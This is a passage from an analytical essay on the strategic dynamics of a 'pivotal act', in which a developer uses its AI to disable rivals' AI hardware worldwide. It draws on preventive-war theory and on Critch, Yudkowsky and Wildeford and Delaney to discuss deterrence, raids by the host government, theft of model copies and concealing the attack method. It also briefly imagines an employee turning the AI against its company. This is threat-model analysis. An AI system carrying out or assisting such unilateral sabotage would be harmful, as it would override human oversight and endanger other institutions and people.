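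Rivals might also develop countermeasures to physical technology. In the 2021 discussion, one participant suggested that chip designers would study how the machines distinguished forbidden chips from permitted ones and design an AI chip that the machines would fail to detect. Another replied that the attacker might need to take further steps to prevent this, but would be able to. That is probably true if the attacker still had its AI and could keep improving the machines. If it had lost the AI, each new chip design would make its existing machines less useful.

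Rivals might not be able to tell for some time whether the attacker had a lasting ability or a single trick. An attacker with only a trick would want rivals to think it could do much more. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked but misleading it about how. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. After a strike on AI hardware, the world would see the effect at once, and the attacker would have to hide only the method.

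The attacker could remove all doubt by disabling something else. But it would then lose its best evidence of restraint, and governments that had been willing to leave it alone might join the others against it. If it did nothing, its rivals would probably become bolder as they repaired their systems and no second attack came.

### Who could reach the attacker in time

Deterrence works best when an attacker can survive long enough to strike again, so the threat of another attack would not protect a team that could not defend itself. An AI able to disable power grids on a different continent might be unable to stop police from entering the team's building. If the police arrested the staff before anyone could give the order, the threat would be useless.

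The developer's own government is the rival most likely to act first. It knows where the developer works, its police can enter without starting a war, and a raid would destroy very little of value. In Powell's terms, its d is close to zero, so even a small expected shift of power towards the developer would justify a raid. The developer might also hesitate to threaten the country where its staff and their families live. Singapore would have the same opportunity in the pact Yudkowsky imagined. If it came to fear its powerful guest, it could try to seize the AI before any great power did.

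Foreign governments would have to consider this seizure as well as the developer. The host state could combine the AI with an army, a diplomatic service and perhaps nuclear weapons, so rivals would expect both a larger shift in power and a stronger defence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a government that wanted to sabotage an American AI project would have to consider that risk. Acting between the strike and the seizure would be much less dangerous, but that period might last only hours.

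Rivals might also try to steal a copy of the AI. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that theft is a kind of sabotage, since it reduces the gap between the two countries. Theft would destroy almost nothing and might avoid a war. After a worldwide strike, however, few countries would have the hardware to run a stolen copy.

The attacker's identity matters most in this short period. A government cannot launch a preventive attack until it knows the target, and investigations of earlier attacks usually took weeks or years. An attacker whose power was growing quickly might therefore not need permanent anonymity. If it became too strong to attack after five months and its rivals took six to identify it, they would be too late. An attacker with a single trick would gain much less from the delay, because its rivals would be repairing their systems while they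 looked for it.

### Fear before any strike

Critch's objection to pivotal acts concerns the period before anyone has revealed such a capability. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that if a laboratory intended to burn the world's GPUs, others would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake and would become more desperate to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. In an earlier post, he also argues that people who leave the laboratory would spread word of its intentions, and that staff elsewhere might fear for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong. Frightened competitors would take more risks with their own AI, increasing the danger that the act was supposed to prevent.

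The laboratory's own managers would have reason to worry too. Critch thinks the chief executive of a technology company would find it unnerving to employ people willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good. Such an employee might decide that the greater good required using the AI against the company, and leave with a copy on a thumb drive.

The theory of preventive war makes his concern more serious, because before a strike, nearly all of the shift in power still lies ahead. Rivals would have the strongest reason to act then, and they would still have their own AI systems to act with. They would also have the least evidence, since they could not yet infer anything from a successful strike and might have to rely on rumours, a former employee's account or a careless remark at a conference. Critch reported in 2022 that no successful AI laboratory was planning a pivotal act,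 at least not alone, so a preventive attack might well target a developer with no such plan.

That developer could deny the rumours, but so could a developer that was planning a strike. To be believed, it would have to give up some secrecy or control, such as by letting rivals inspect its data centres or giving outsiders a veto over how it used its best system. Critch prefers that many institutions make a change together, partly because this would not keep "setting off alarm bells" about one group's plan to change the whole world by itself.
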